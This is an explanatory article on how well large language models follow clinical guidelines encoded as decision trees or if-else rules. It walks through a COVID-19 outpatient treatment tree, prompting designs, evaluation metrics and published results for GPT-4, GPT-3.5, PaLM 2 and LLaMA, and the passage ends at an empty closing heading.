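# Can large language models reliably follow clinical guidelines written as decision trees or if-else rules?

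## Guidelines as procedures, and what following one means

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations, based on evidence and expert consensus, for treating a defined group of patients. Doctors use guidelines to decide who needs a scan, which drug to prescribe and when to refer someone to a specialist. Many recommendations pair a condition with an action, and a programmer can rewrite these as a tree of yes/no questions or a chain of if-else rules. Since at least 2023, researchers have given large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) these trees or chains with a patient description, to test whether the model reaches the recommendation the guideline prescribes. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Oniani, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this with guidance on treating COVID-19 outside hospital.

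### From prose to rules

The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. This definition doesn't require a flowchart. A flowchart suits the parts of a guideline where the experts could state exactly which patient facts determine the choice. Patient facts are the values the guideline uses, such as age, weight or kidney function, extracted from the case description. Other parts deliberately leave the choice to the doctor. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, for example, tells clinicians that guideline recommendations are not fixed protocols and that their own judgment remains paramount.

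*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 US guideline documents for conversion into decision trees. It discarded 827, about one in six, because they lacked a concrete condition and action, and another 127 as near-duplicates. Of the remaining 3,796, 2,800 became decision trees that passed an automatic check for clear conditions and complete branches. The convertible share of guidelines as a whole is probably lower, since the 4,750 were passages that already looked like recommendations.

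This invented example of such a tree covers pain relief for a sprained ankle and is far too simple for real use. The eGFR is a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, and a value below 30 means they work badly.

```
Past stomach ulcer?
|-- yes: paracetamol
|-- no:  eGFR below 30?
         |-- yes: paracetamol
         |-- no:  Aged 65 or over?
                  |-- yes: ibuprofen plus a stomach-protecting drug
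                  |-- no:  ibuprofen
```

The same rules as an if-else chain:

```
if past ulcer:           paracetamol
else if eGFR < 30:       paracetamol
else if age >= 65:       ibuprofen plus a stomach-protecting drug
else:                    ibuprofen
```

Each question in the tree is a node, each final recommendation is a leaf, and the sequence of answered questions that leads to a leaf is a path. An encoding is a guideline rewritten as a tree, if-else text or code, so both blocks above are encodings. They are equivalent because they give the same drug for all eight combinations of the three yes/no answers. In *MedDM*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2023) built 1,202 trees from flowcharts in medical books and guidelines, and described how to convert between the two forms in either direction. The chain's third line applies only to patients who match neither of the first two, which is explicit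 in the tree but not in the chain. If that line were moved to the top, a 70-year-old with an old ulcer would get ibuprofen.

The notation of Shen and colleagues makes this exact. A guideline rule is a function

$$Y = f(X), \qquad X = (x_1, \ldots, x_n),$$

where $X$ is the set of patient facts and $Y$ the recommendation. The tree for $f$ consists of tests $a_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i(X)]$. Each test equals 1 if its condition $g_i$, for instance "eGFR below 30", holds for this patient, and 0 if it does not. Running the tree on $X$ activates a path

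$$\pi_f(X) = (a_{i_1}, a_{i_2}, \ldots, a_{i_k}),$$

and the tests along that path jointly pick out the leaf. Take a 71-year-old with no ulcer and an eGFR of 55. The three tests come out 0, 0, 1, and the leaf is ibuprofen with a stomach-protecting drug. For a patient with a past ulcer the path is one test long, and kidney function never comes into it.

Any complete $X$ activates exactly one path, so a tree sorts all possible patients into a finite number of groups (four, in the ankle example). If $X$ is incomplete, for example because the doctor's note contains no kidney result, the tree may have no answer. Li and colleagues let the model reply "Unable to determine" in such cases, which prompts a further question to the patient.

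Ordinary software can run a function like $f$ without a language model, and programmers were writing guidelines as software decades ago. A group of experts from universities, government and industry drew up the Arden Syntax, a language for medical rules, in 1989, and it became an official standard in 1992. Each Arden module holds the logic for a single decision. The PROforma language links decisions and actions into networks that unfold over time. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) used it for blood-pressure care in pharmacies in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*.

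Both languages need $X$ as structured data, meaning named fields with values, and supplying those values was a persistent difficulty. In an Arden module, the instructions for fetching them from the local database are written inside curly braces, and staff had to rewrite these instructions at every hospital with a different system. *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018) recounts how specialists came to call this the "curly braces problem". The difficulty remained in 2020, when Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, encoded COVID-19 guidance in PROforma in about three weeks, with 46 data definitions. They report that connecting a related tool to a Liverpool hospital's records was significantly harder than the encoding. Much of a hospital's information about a patient is also in free-text notes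 rather than structured fields. A language model is meant to fill this gap because it can take in the notes as written.

### Dividing the work between model and program

Published systems for applying an encoded guideline to a case written in prose fall into four designs, which differ in how much of the work the model does.

In stepwise routing, a program asks the model one node's question at a time and uses the answer to choose the next node. The Pittsburgh group's tree method works this way, and *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for headache, back pain and prostate cancer. When a guideline requires, say, two of three symptoms, its program asks the model about each symptom separately and then counts how many are present.

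In single-prompt execution, the model receives the whole procedure and the patient's case at once and works through the steps without an outside program tracking which one it has reached. Oniani and colleagues also tested this approach, using a prompt with a seven-step if-else description and five worked examples.

A rule executor is ordinary code that applies the guideline's rules to patient facts, so the model does none of the branching and the same input always gives the same output. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model extracts the facts, the executor follows the graph to the permitted recommendations, and the model then writes the treatment plan.

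A model can also learn the rules during training. Shen and colleagues ran their encoded rules on sampled patient facts to generate thousands of questions with known answers, then trained a model on them. That model handles new cases without a tree in the prompt or a separate executor.

### Where a fault can enter

Go back to the ankle and suppose that the patient is 71, has never had an ulcer and has an eGFR of 28. The right answer is paracetamol. There are three quite different ways to get it wrong:

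- The encoding misstates the guideline. Whoever typed the tree wrote "below 20" instead of "below 30", so a value of 28 passes.
- The model misreads the patient. The note gives an eGFR of 28, down from 55 in the spring, and the model picks up the 55.
- The model takes the wrong branch. It reports the 28 correctly and carries on to the age question all the same.

Each of these faults leads to the same leaf, ibuprofen with a stomach-protecting drug, which the toy guideline rules out for people with failing kidneys. Someone who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which fault occurred, but each needs a different repair: correcting the tree, improving the extraction, or no longer letting the model choose the branch.

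Encoding faithfulness is how closely an encoding matches its source guideline. Both people and models can introduce errors during encoding, before the rules are applied to any patient. The guideline itself may also be unclear. When Sutton and colleagues discussed the blood-pressure guideline they planned to encode, they found ambiguities that needed further clinical input. Deng and colleagues used a language model to draft their decision trees, but the drafts sometimes contained the wrong number of required criteria, and the team had to find these errors by hand.

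The choice of design determines which faults remain possible and how easily anyone can find them. A rule executor prevents the model from taking a wrong branch, but it will apply a mistyped threshold every time, and Lu and colleagues stress that it can be only as reliable as the facts it receives. Stepwise routing has the advantage of logging every answer, but the log may not show why an answer is wrong. If the model wrongly answers "no" to "Is the eGFR below 30?", it may have found the wrong number or compared the right number incorrectly. With single-prompt execution, an investigator has only whatever working the model wrote down.

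### What to measure

A model is reliable if it gets the right result across cases and across repeated runs of the same case. Most tests use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, usually invented for the test. The simplest score is outcome accuracy, the share of cases in which the final recommendation matches the reference answer.

How well a test measures guideline following depends on where its reference answers come from. Large tests often take these answers from an encoded version of the guideline. For example, in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract trees from guidelines and then write a case to fit each path. They checked a sample for mistakes and reported few. But if an encoding error goes unnoticed, a model that reproduces it will score higher than one that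 follows the actual guideline.

Plain accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients should see a specialist. The system refers 25 patients, including 18 of those 20.

| | Should be referred | Should not be referred |
|---|---|---|
| System refers | 18 | 7 |
| System does not refer | 2 | 73 |

Precision is the share of the system's referrals that were right, 18 out of 25, or 0.72. Recall is the share of needed referrals that it made, 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The F-score (in full, F1) combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

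$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.72 \times 0.90}{0.72 + 0.90} = 0.80.$$

Accuracy in this example is 91%. A system that never referred anybody would still reach 80%, with a recall of zero. When there are several possible recommendations, researchers usually compute the scores for each one and average them. The F-score treats a missed referral and a needless one as equally bad, which few doctors would accept, so it helps to see precision and recall separately.

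Repeated runs matter because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices, does not fully remove this variation. Oniani and colleagues note that the GPT models did not always return the same output for the same seed. They averaged over four runs, and Deng and colleagues made five. An average does not show whether the errors fall on the same patients each time. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in each of four runs. If it fails the same tenth of patients every time, 90% of patients get the right answer in all four runs. If the errors instead fall on patients independently in each run, that share is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The second system is much harder to supervise, because no one can list in advance the patients it fails.

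Path faithfulness is how closely the steps a model takes or states match the steps the guideline prescribes. Suppose a model skips the ulcer question. For a patient with both an old ulcer and an eGFR of 28, it still recommends paracetamol because of the low eGFR, which counts as correct under outcome accuracy. But it recommends ibuprofen for the next patient, who has an ulcer and healthy kidneys. Chen and colleagues make the same point about real guidelines, where skipped or misordered steps can produce decisions that look correct but are unsafe.

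Chen and colleagues found that the model that followed the reference path most closely did not have the most accurate final decisions. They gave 16 models the guideline and a complete case description, and scored each model's stated path by its distance from the reference path, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst). GPT-5.4 stayed closest, at 28.4, but only 63.1% of its final decisions were right. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest accuracy, 75.8%, with a distance of 41.2. This can happen because one wrong answer at the last node leaves the path almost intact but still leads to the wrong leaf.

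The definition of the path also depends on the design. In stepwise routing, the path is the program's record of the branches it took, while in single-prompt execution it is the model's written account of its steps, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

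## How a language model is led through the COVID-19 treatment guideline

Oniani and colleagues encoded a roadmap for treating COVID-19 outside hospital. It came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), and was last updated in February 2023. The team revised it slightly on its physicians' advice and made body weight a key factor, because many doses depend on it.

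The roadmap lists three drugs for people at high risk of severe disease. Paxlovid is a five-day course of tablets that combines nirmatrelvir with ritonavir. Remdesivir is infused into a vein on three consecutive days, so the patient must be able to get to an infusion centre or agree to be admitted to hospital. Molnupiravir is a five-day course of capsules. People at low risk get monitoring and supportive care.

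### Thirteen paths, eight recommendations

Oniani and colleagues published their tree as a drawing. The tree below is a reconstruction from the reference answers for their 39 invented patients. It matches all 39 answers, but the original may word or order the questions differently. NIH stands for the US National Institutes of Health.

```
Positive COVID-19 test?
|-- no:  vaccination and booster
|-- yes: Needs hospital care or extra oxygen?
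    |-- yes: check CDC/IDSA/NIH guidance
    |-- no:  Risk factor for severe COVID-19?
        |-- no:  supportive care
        |-- yes: Aged 12 or over, and at least 40 kg?
            |-- no:  Able to get remdesivir?
            |        |-- yes: remdesivir, dose by weight
            |        |-- no:  supportive care
            |-- yes: eGFR below 30, or liver impairment?
                |-- yes: Able to get remdesivir?
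                |        |-- yes: remdesivir, standard dose
                |        |-- no:  Aged 18 or over?
                |                 |-- yes: molnupiravir
                |                 |-- no:  supportive care
                |-- no:  Takes drugs that conflict with Paxlovid?
                    |-- yes: Able to get remdesivir?
                    |        |-- yes: remdesivir, standard dose
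                    |        |-- no:  Aged 18 or over?
                    |                 |-- yes: molnupiravir
                    |                 |-- no:  supportive care
                    |-- no:  eGFR 60 or above?
                             |-- yes: Paxlovid, full dose
                             |-- no:  Paxlovid, reduced dose
```

Some of these limits can't be determined exactly from the 39 patients. Patients with an eGFR of 61 or more get the full dose of Paxlovid and those with 32 get the reduced dose, so the cutoff could be anywhere in between. The figure of 60 comes from a comparable hospital flowchart, UChicago Medicine's *UCM Recommendations for Outpatient COVID-19 Treatment*. The lower limits for Paxlovid (12 years, 40 kg, an eGFR of 30) also appear in The Medical Letter's *Treatment of COVID-19 in High-Risk Outpatients*, which restricts molnupiravir to adults who are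 not pregnant. The original tree may well include a pregnancy question, since many of the descriptions include the words "not pregnant", but none of the 39 patients is pregnant, so their answers can't confirm this.

The full dose of Paxlovid is 300 mg of nirmatrelvir with 100 mg of ritonavir, twice a day. The reduced dose lowers only the nirmatrelvir, to 150 mg. The standard dose of remdesivir is 200 mg on the first day and 100 mg on each of the next two. Patients under 40 kg get 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, then 2.5 mg per kilogram.

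The tree has thirteen endpoints. Supportive care appears at four of them, standard-dose remdesivir at two and molnupiravir at two, while the other five recommendations appear once each. Recommendations repeat because a patient may be unable to take Paxlovid for several reasons (failing kidneys, a damaged liver or other medicines), and each time the doctor checks whether remdesivir is available and, if it isn't, whether the patient is an adult. Oniani and colleagues represent each recommendation as a single node where several branches can rejoin, so they count eight leaves and thirteen paths. They wrote three patient cases for each path (one easy, one medium and one hard), for a total of 39.

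When branches rejoin, a correct recommendation can hide an earlier mistake. One of the medium patients is a 17-year-old who weighs 40 kg, has an eGFR of 29, takes drugs that conflict with Paxlovid and has permission for remdesivir. If the model wrongly decides that her kidneys work well enough for Paxlovid, the program moves on to the question about conflicting drugs. The model answers yes, and the path still ends at standard-dose remdesivir, the right recommendation.

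### One question at a time: BDT

The Binary Decision Tree (BDT) method is the group's version of stepwise routing. The program starts at the top of the tree and runs a procedure, simplified here from the published pseudocode. M is the language model, and the left branch means yes.

```
BDT(node, responses):
1   if node has no branches:
        return its recommendation, with responses
2   O1 = M(P1 + question at node)
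3   add O1 to responses
4   O2 = M(request for YES or NO + P2 + question at node + O1)
5   if O2 is "YES":  return BDT(left branch, responses)
6   if O2 is "NO":   return BDT(right branch, responses)
7   otherwise:       raise an exception
```

Line 1 is the stopping rule: at a leaf, the program returns the recommendation together with every answer it has collected on the way.

At any other node, the program calls the model twice. In the answering call (line 2), it sends the question at the current node along with the prompt P1, which contains the task description, the full patient description and several worked examples. The model replies in prose, for example "The patient has an eGFR of 32, so kidney function is reduced but not severely." Line 3 stores that reply.

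The program cannot branch on a sentence, so line 4 makes a yes/no call to reduce the reply to one word. The prompt for this call, P2, has its own task description and examples but no description of the patient, so the model must rely on the question and the reply from the answering call. If that reply contains the wrong kidney value, the yes/no call cannot correct it. The advantage is that stray details in the patient's history cannot distract the model at this step.

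In lines 5 and 6, the procedure calls itself on the next node (recursion). It passes along the stored replies but never inserts them into a later prompt, so each answering call starts afresh from the patient's description. The reconstructed tree checks the eGFR twice, once against a limit of 30 and once against 60. The model could in principle read two different values from the same text, and the procedure has no step that would detect the discrepancy.

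If the yes/no call returns anything else, such as "unclear" or a whole sentence, line 7 stops the program with an error and the patient gets no recommendation. Taken literally, even "Yes." with a full stop would fail the comparison, though a working program may tidy the text first. The pseudocode doesn't retry the call, and it has no branch for facts missing from the description, unlike the trees of Li and colleagues, which include "Unable to determine". A model that lacks a fact must either guess or trigger the exception. For a treatment decision, the exception is probably better, because a person then has to look at the case.

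### The whole procedure in one prompt: CoT-FSP

The group uses the name Chain-of-Thought-Few-Shot Prompting (CoT-FSP) for its single-prompt method with the seven-step if-else description. "Chain of thought" refers to intermediate reasoning steps, and "few-shot" refers to the five worked examples in the prompt.

At each step the model either picks a recommendation, which ends the chain, or moves on to a later step. Step one is to determine whether the patient has COVID-19; if not, the recommendation is vaccination and a booster. Step two covers whether the patient needs hospital care or more oxygen, and step three covers risk factors. For patients at risk, steps four, five and seven cover Paxlovid, remdesivir and molnupiravir, apparently in that order. Oniani and colleagues do not describe step six. If no drug is suitable, the chain ends in monitoring and supportive care.

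Seven steps can cover thirteen paths because a chain needs each fallback only once. The question about access to remdesivir appears three times in the reconstructed tree, but the chain needs only one remdesivir step, since every patient who cannot have Paxlovid reaches it. The drawback is that some steps contain several decisions. To decide whether Paxlovid is suitable, the model has to consider the patient's age, weight, kidneys, liver and other medicines, and then choose between two doses. The prompt presents this as one step, and the model might not write out each part.

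Each of the five examples pairs an invented patient with a complete step-by-step answer. Oniani and colleagues chose complicated cases to prepare the model for difficult ones.

### A graph that the model reads: PAGC

Program-Aided Graph Construction (PAGC) also uses a single prompt, but the guideline is written as Python code. The code uses networkx, a graph library, to define a node for each patient characteristic and each recommendation, and to link them. The prompt also contains five worked examples and an algorithm for selecting the nodes that match the patient and joining them into a path. The name resembles that of program-aided language models, an earlier technique in which a model writes code and an interpreter runs it. PAGC does not need to run any code, because the model reads the program as text and predicts the result.

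*ChatGPT-CARE*, by Wang, Visweswaran and colleagues, describes more fully a forerunner of this method that the same Pittsburgh group first posted in August 2023. Their prompt contained a Python function that takes a list of nodes and returns the path to a treatment. At first they ran this function in a real interpreter on the nodes the model had picked. For some patients it returned nothing, because it accepted only nodes on a single path and the model had sometimes picked nodes from two paths.

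This could easily happen with the 17-year-old whose eGFR is 29. She matches both the node for failing kidneys and the node for conflicting drugs, but no path in the reconstructed tree contains both answers. A model that correctly listed every node she matches would therefore give the function an impossible combination.

Wang and colleagues then had the model carry out the function itself in its reply. It gave the right result in most cases, even when the nodes came from different paths. They call this a kind of flexibility but warn that the model may behave differently from a real interpreter. The warning matters more than the praise, because an empty result from the interpreter, though inconvenient, showed that the patient's facts did not fit together on any path. When the model imitates the function, that signal is lost, and a doctor who reads the recommendation cannot tell whether the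 facts fit one path or the model combined nodes from several.

Of the forerunner's five worked examples, the first followed the longest path in the graph, the next two covered short paths of three and four nodes, and the last two came from mistakes the model had made during development. All five included irrelevant details and explained how to recognise and ignore them. Such examples probably help, but they also tailor the prompt to the kinds of patient its makers had already tested it on.

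Later work also uses a single prompt but writes guidelines in a different notation. *MedGUIDE* (2025), for example, supplies the decision tree as JSON, a plain-text format for nested data.

### The patient born on 11 May 1989

One of the hard cases in the appendix to Oniani and colleagues' paper gives the patient's date of birth instead of an age. The patient weighs 40 kg, has a positive COVID-19 test, "a peculiar genetic blood disorder" and a filtration rate of 32, takes no other medicines and can get remdesivir. The reference answer is the reduced dose of Paxlovid. The reconstructed tree reaches it in seven questions, so BDT needs fourteen calls. The last column shows the recommendation that would result if the model answered only that row's question wrong.

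| Question | Information in the description | What the model must do | Right answer | Result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test? | Positive "NAAT" for COVID-19 | Recognise a synonym | Yes | Vaccination and booster |
| Hospital care or extra oxygen? | No need for more oxygen; no mention of hospital | Infer from silence | No | Check CDC/IDSA/NIH guidance |
| Risk factor? | Genetic blood disorder | Infer from medical knowledge | Yes | Supportive care |
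| Aged 12 or over, at least 40 kg? | Born 11 May 1989; 40 kg | Calculate an age; compare a weight | Yes | Remdesivir, dose by weight |
| eGFR below 30, or liver impairment? | 32, "abnormally low"; liver normal | Compare numbers | No | Remdesivir, standard dose |
| Conflicting drugs? | "Refrains from" any additional medications | Recognise a synonym | No | Remdesivir, standard dose |
| eGFR 60 or above? | 32 | Compare numbers | No | Paxlovid, full dose |

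NAAT stands for nucleic acid amplification test, a category that includes PCR tests. The description also states that the test was for COVID-19, so the synonym causes little trouble here. A description in the earlier study reported only a positive NAAT, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly took this to mean a COVID-19 test.

The patient needs no extra oxygen, but the description doesn't mention hospital care, so the model has to assume that the answer to the hospital question is no. That assumption is sensible here, but models generally fill gaps in unpredictable ways. When a description in the forerunner study left out whether the patient could get remdesivir, the tool assumed access when it used GPT-3.5 and no access when it used GPT-4. In the COVID-19 tree, that difference alone can change the treatment.

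For the risk factor, the model has to match an unnamed genetic blood disorder to the guideline's list of conditions. Sickle cell disease is an obvious candidate, but the disorder could also be one that carries a different risk. The physicians who reviewed the forerunner's replies objected to one that classed genetic blood disorders as a type of sickle cell disease, when sickle cell disease is a type of genetic blood disorder. A model that makes this mistake might still correctly answer yes to the risk factor question.

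A model can get this patient's age wrong by years and still give the right answer, although working it out from the date of birth and today's date looks like the hardest step. The patient was 34 when the study appeared in January 2024, and the only age limit on this path is 12, so the model can assume any current date from May 2001 onwards. The calculation would matter much more for a teenager. Another of the hard patients is "in her 19th year", which makes her 18, the youngest age for molnupiravir. A model that takes her to be 19 would still choose the right drug.

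The weight is a sharper test because it lies exactly on the limit. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes classed patients who weighed more than 40 kg as weighing less, and that GPT-4 made far fewer numerical mistakes. If the model makes this error here, the program goes to the branch for small patients, and since remdesivir is available, the recommendation is remdesivir by weight. At 40 kg that comes to

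$$5 \times 40 = 200 \text{ mg}, \qquad 2.5 \times 40 = 100 \text{ mg},$$

which happens to equal the standard dose. The amount would be right for an adult on remdesivir, but the patient would be attending three infusions when tablets would do.

For the kidney question, the patient's filtration rate of 32 is "abnormally low" and signifies impaired kidney function, but it does not rule out Paxlovid because it is above the limit of 30. In BDT, a vague reply to the answering call, such as "Yes, kidney function is impaired", would be enough to make the yes/no call choose the wrong branch. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 handled the same value correctly, placing 32 in the category above 30 and moving on to the node for patients without severe impairment.

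The question about other medicines is easy here because the patient takes none. When patients do take medicines, their descriptions state whether these conflict with Paxlovid and never name a potentially conflicting drug. The 39 patients therefore don't test whether the model can recognise a conflict from a drug's name. It would need to do so with a real medication list, which might include amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that The Medical Letter gives as a reason not to use Paxlovid.

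In the if-else chain, the same patient takes one call, which ends at step four. A correct reply would run roughly as follows: the test is positive, so go to step two; the patient needs neither hospital care nor oxygen, so go to step three; the blood disorder is a risk factor, so go to step four; Paxlovid is suitable, at the reduced dose because of the filtration rate. The synonyms, inferences and calculations are the same as in BDT, but the last four rows of the table now fall within the single step for Paxlovid, and how carefully they are worked through depends on the model.

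The phrase "can get remdesivir" is irrelevant to this patient, since Paxlovid comes first, but it also affects the two methods differently. In BDT, every answering call includes the phrase, but the program never asks the model about remdesivir as long as the earlier answers are right. In the chain, the prompt contains the remdesivir step from the start, along with the description of a patient who plainly qualifies for it, so a model could jump ahead to that step and no program would stop it.

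### Calls, records and the order of questions

| | BDT | If-else prompt (CoT-FSP) | Graph prompt (PAGC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the 1989 patient | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Who enforces the order of questions | The program | The model | The model |
| Record of the path | A free-text reply for each node | The steps the model writes out | The nodes and path the model writes out |
| Can the model skip a question? | No | Yes | Yes |
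| Check on malformed output | Exception unless YES or NO | None in the pseudocode | None in the pseudocode |

Running one patient through each of the thirteen paths in the reconstructed tree would take 73 questions, or 146 calls, compared with 13 calls for either single-prompt method. All 39 patients would take 438 calls instead of 39, and every answering call repeats the patient's description and the worked examples. Oniani and colleagues spent about $500 on GPT-4 and $150 on GPT-3.5 Turbo for all their experiments, but they did not break the spending down by method.

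BDT leaves a record that someone can check node by node, but the pseudocode stores only the free-text replies and not the YES or NO that followed each one. Suppose the model correctly writes that the filtration rate (eGFR) is 32 and above the limit, but the yes/no call then returns YES to "eGFR below 30?". An investigator would have to work out from the next reply, which concerns remdesivir, that the program had taken the wrong branch. Storing the YES or NO as well would take almost no extra effort.

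BDT guarantees only the order of the questions. The program puts the kidney question before the drug question for every patient, and the model's output can't change that order, but the model still supplies the answer at each node. With the if-else and graph prompts, the order also depends on whether the model follows the prompt.

Oniani and colleagues suggest that a future version of BDT could reduce the number of calls by skipping nodes when one reply contains enough information to answer several questions. But the system would need a way to decide whether an earlier reply answers a later question. If the model made that decision, the program would no longer guarantee that each question gets its own answer.

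## Results on 39 invented COVID-19 patients

Oniani and colleagues worded their 39 patient descriptions at three levels of difficulty. Easy descriptions stay close to the guideline's own phrases, medium ones use synonyms, and hard ones depart further from the guideline and add irrelevant or subtle details. For example, three patients reach molnupiravir by the same path. The easy description states that the patient "does not have hepatic impairment", the medium one says that the patient has a donated liver that "is functioning well", and the hard one says that the patient has always looked after her liver, "and her liver thanks her for that".

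The group tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's much smaller LLaMA-13b. Each model used the stepwise tree (BDT), the if-else prompt (CoT-FSP) and the graph prompt (PAGC). As a baseline, each model also answered from the patient's description with no guideline or worked examples. The group ran each combination of model and method four times on all 39 patients, producing 156 answers per combination.

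### Scores for the final recommendation

These are the F-scores that Oniani and colleagues report, averaged over the four runs.

| Model | BDT | If-else prompt | Graph prompt | No guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-13b | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 scored 0.97 with the if-else prompt and got a perfect score with BDT, a difference of about one patient in 39 per run. That is far too small to show that stepwise routing suits GPT-4 better than a single prompt. The gap is wider for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.16) and PaLM 2 (0.13), so weaker models may gain more when a program keeps track of the current question.

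LLaMA-13b was an exception to that pattern. It reached only 0.37 with BDT, did slightly better with the graph prompt, and gained nothing from the if-else prompt. Oniani and colleagues point to the model's small size and suggest a larger LLaMA might do better. The graph prompt worked well only with GPT-4, perhaps because weaker models are worse at imitating a program.

The group designed three levels of difficulty but published no separate scores for them, so it is unclear whether the weaker models failed on unusual wording or on the logic. They also do not state how they averaged the F-score over the eight recommendations. If they weighted all eight equally, a model with one wrong answer among the 156 could still have a score that rounds to 1.00.

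The baseline scores need careful reading because a model without the guideline cannot know that the tree's fixed answer to a negative test is "Vaccination and booster is recommended", however much it knows about COVID-19. PaLM 2's baseline score of 0.01 is lower than a system would get by recommending supportive care to every patient, which is the right answer for 12 of the 39. PaLM 2 most likely gave replies that the scoring program could not match to any of the eight recommendations, but Oniani and colleagues do not describe how it matched them.

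The baseline also lacks both the guideline and the worked examples that the other methods include. A model given the guideline as ordinary prose would have been a more useful comparison. Without one, the study shows that the guideline and examples together raise the score, but not that a tree or an if-else chain works better than the original text.

### The physicians' ratings

Seven of the sixteen combinations scored above 0.5 and went on to a second stage. Two physicians from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, both of whom co-wrote the study, rated seven responses from each combination, 49 in all, without knowing which model had produced them. They scored each response from 0 to 2 on incorrect medical content, omission of the patient's facts, and possible harm, with 2 meaning no fault. For harm, 1 meant mild or moderate harm and 0 meant death or severe harm.

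| Combination | F-score | Incorrect content | Omissions | Possible harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, if-else prompt | 0.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4, graph prompt | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| PaLM 2, BDT | 0.71 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, BDT | 0.85 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| PaLM 2, if-else prompt | 0.58 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
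| GPT-3.5 Turbo, if-else prompt | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4, BDT | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.10 |

GPT-4 with BDT ranked first in the automatic scoring but last in the physicians' scoring. Its harm score of 1.29 corresponds to 9 of 14 possible points across seven responses, a loss of five points. Since a response can lose at most two points, the physicians saw possible harm in at least three of the seven. By the same calculation, at least three contained incorrect medical content and at least four left out something about the patient.

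Oniani and colleagues call this result interesting but do not explain it. They consider it promising that every combination averaged above 1.00, which is a generous reading given what a single point means on the harm scale.

One possible reason is that the F-score covers only the final recommendation, while the physicians judged a written response. BDT returns a separate reply for each question, and a reply can contain a false statement or leave out most of the patient's history even when the model reaches the right leaf. But PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the same method and lost few points or none, so the format can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may have written longer replies that gave the physicians more to criticise. Readers can't check this because the paper reproduces none of the 49 responses and doesn't specify whether the physicians saw the separate replies or only the final text.

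Chance could also explain the reversal. The physicians rated responses from a fifth run with a new random seed, and GPT-4 may have done worse in that run. But it had a perfect score over the first four runs, and at least three faulty responses out of seven would be a large drop for a change of seed to cause. The reversal would also appear if someone had matched the anonymous ratings to the wrong models, though there is no evidence of this.

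The paper also doesn't specify which patients the seven responses were for, or whether they were the same for all seven combinations. If PaLM 2 with BDT gets about 71% of patients right, the chance of it getting seven random patients all right is $0.71^7$, or about 9%. Its perfect ratings were therefore either a lucky result or based on patients who were easier than average.

The physicians' agreement is hard to judge as well. In a trial round of ten questions, it was measured with Gwet's AC1, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree. They scored 0.87 for incorrect content, 0.77 for harm and 0.60 for omissions, then discussed the omissions and settled all their differences. In the main round, every average is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests one rating per response rather than two independent ones.

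The ratings cover too few responses to rank the methods. But they are a reason not to treat an F-score of 1.00 as proof that an answer is safe, because the text around a correct recommendation may still mislead the doctor reading it.

### ChatGPT-CARE, the 2023 forerunner

In an earlier paper, *ChatGPT, Enhanced with Clinical Practice Guidelines, is a Superior Decision Support Tool*, the same group (Wang, Visweswaran and colleagues, 2023) tested the early graph prompt, which they named ChatGPT-CARE, on 45 patient descriptions. Thirty-nine of these covered the thirteen paths at three levels of difficulty. Physicians wrote the other six, which had no fixed answer. Two specialists in lung disease and critical care rated the tool against ordinary ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both.

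The specialists rated ChatGPT-CARE more accurate and clearer than ordinary ChatGPT at every level, and the GPT-4 version most accurate. But they gave the same rating only 64% of the time overall (70% for accuracy, 74% for false statements and 49% for clarity). As in the later study, ordinary ChatGPT had no guideline to work from, so its lower accuracy is not surprising.

The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT-CARE made more false statements than plain GPT-3.5 on easy and medium descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the plain model's brief, vague replies, which contained little that could be false. ChatGPT-CARE reasoned from details of the patient's case and sometimes got them wrong. A similar effect may explain the poor ratings of GPT-4 with BDT.

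The two studies also share patients, though their descriptions were edited. The forerunner gives no information about oxygen or hospital care for a 31-year-old with a genetic blood disorder and a 19-year-old with a bone marrow transplant. In the 2024 set, the first "does not need increased oxygen" and the second needs neither oxygen nor hospital care. These additions make the reference answers easier to defend, since following a decision tree requires the facts it branches on. They also make the test easier, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made opposite assumptions when facts were missing, as they sometimes will be in a doctor's note.

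### Obsolete models and a doubtful follow-up

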